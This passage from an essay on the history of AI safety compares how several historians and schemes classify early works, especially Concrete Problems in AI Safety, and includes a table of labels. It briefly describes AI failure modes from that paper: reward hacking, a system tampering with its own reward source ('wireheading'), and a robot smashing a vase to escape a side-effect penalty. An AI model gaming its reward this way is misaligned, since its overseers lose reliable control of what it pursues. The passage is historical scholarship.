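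Much of the paper explains why obvious remedies fail. If the designers penalized the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, it would try to prevent changes that other people make. They could instead penalize "empowerment", a measure of how precisely the robot's actions control what happens next. But a button that cuts off power to a million houses has only two settings, so it counts as one bit of empowerment. The robot might also smash a vase now to reduce its empowerment, because it would no longer have the option of smashing it later.

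Krueger treats *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as part of a turning point in 2016, and Ngo treats it as an early step in a partial paradigm shift. Rice and Naik call it a "landmark". Burden and colleagues never mention it, which is surprising because their history praises the move to experiments. They discuss *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which came out a year later and tested several of the same problems. *Concrete Problems* fits both sides of Case's divide, since the robot in its examples sometimes fails because it takes instructions too literally and sometimes because conditions have changed.

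"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was less of a break with earlier work than "turning point" suggests. Amodei and colleagues did distance themselves from talk of superintelligence, which they thought could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". But they described reward hacking as a generalization of "wireheading", in which a system tampers with its own source of reward, and noted that MIRI had already studied this. They also said that machine learning already had a large literature on safe exploration and distributional shift. The paper's novelty was to list these problems together, in terms that machine learning researchers used, and to suggest experiments for them.

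Later writers used the paper in different ways. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a landmark in a passage that defines AI safety as the study of long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, although the earlier paper concentrated on practical accidents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the earlier paper's problems to introduce safety in general, and adds that a later survey widened the subject to include monitoring and effects on whole systems.

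### Disagreements about facts and about purpose

The table below labels each work under each scheme. A foundation is a work the field builds on, a side branch belongs to a neighbouring subject, and a turning point helps start a new era. Many of the schemes' authors never mention these works, so most of the labels follow from a scheme's criterion and dates.

| Scheme | Wiener, 1960 | Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | Symposium, 2005 | *Concrete Problems*, 2016 |
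|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and Naik | Prehistory | Prehistory | Side branch | Foundation |
| Burden and colleagues | Prehistory | Prehistory | Side branch | Foundation |
| Case | Foundation | Foundation | Side branch | Foundation |
| Longterm Wiki | Prehistory | Prehistory | Side branch | Foundation |
| Ngo | Prehistory | Prehistory | Side branch | Turning point |
| Krueger | Prehistory | Prehistory | Side branch | Turning point |
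| Table of 323 events | Prehistory | Prehistory | Side branch | Foundation |
| Beard and Torres | Prehistory | Side branch | Side branch | Side branch |
| Kind | Prehistory | Side branch | Prehistory | Side branch |
| The field's name | Prehistory | Prehistory | Side branch | Turning point |
| Safety engineering | Side branch | Foundation | Side branch | Turning point |

Evidence could settle some of the differences. Citation records would show how many researchers used Weld and Etzioni's constraints. Someone could test whether *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was a turning point by counting papers on side effects before and after 2016 and checking which of the later ones cite it. Grant records can show when money arrived, and repeated surveys of the same researchers can show when opinions changed. The date SIAI changed its name is also on record.

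Other differences are not real disagreements. Burden and colleagues end an era in 2014 and Krueger starts one in 2016, but both dates could be right, because the first marks a change in methods of argument and the second marks a change in what researchers said to Krueger.

Some differences would remain even if historians agreed on every date, grant and citation. Historians who think the field exists to stop machines from causing harm of any size would treat Weld and Etzioni's paper as a foundation, while those who think it exists to prevent extinction would treat it as at most the source of a useful technique from a neighbouring subject. The symposium's place depends on whether building ethical principles into ordinary machines is part of AI safety.

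Words such as "landmark" imply both that a work had influence, which a historian can check, and that it moved the field in a direction worth taking. Someone who thinks the field should concentrate on superintelligence could agree that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was influential and still consider it a distraction.
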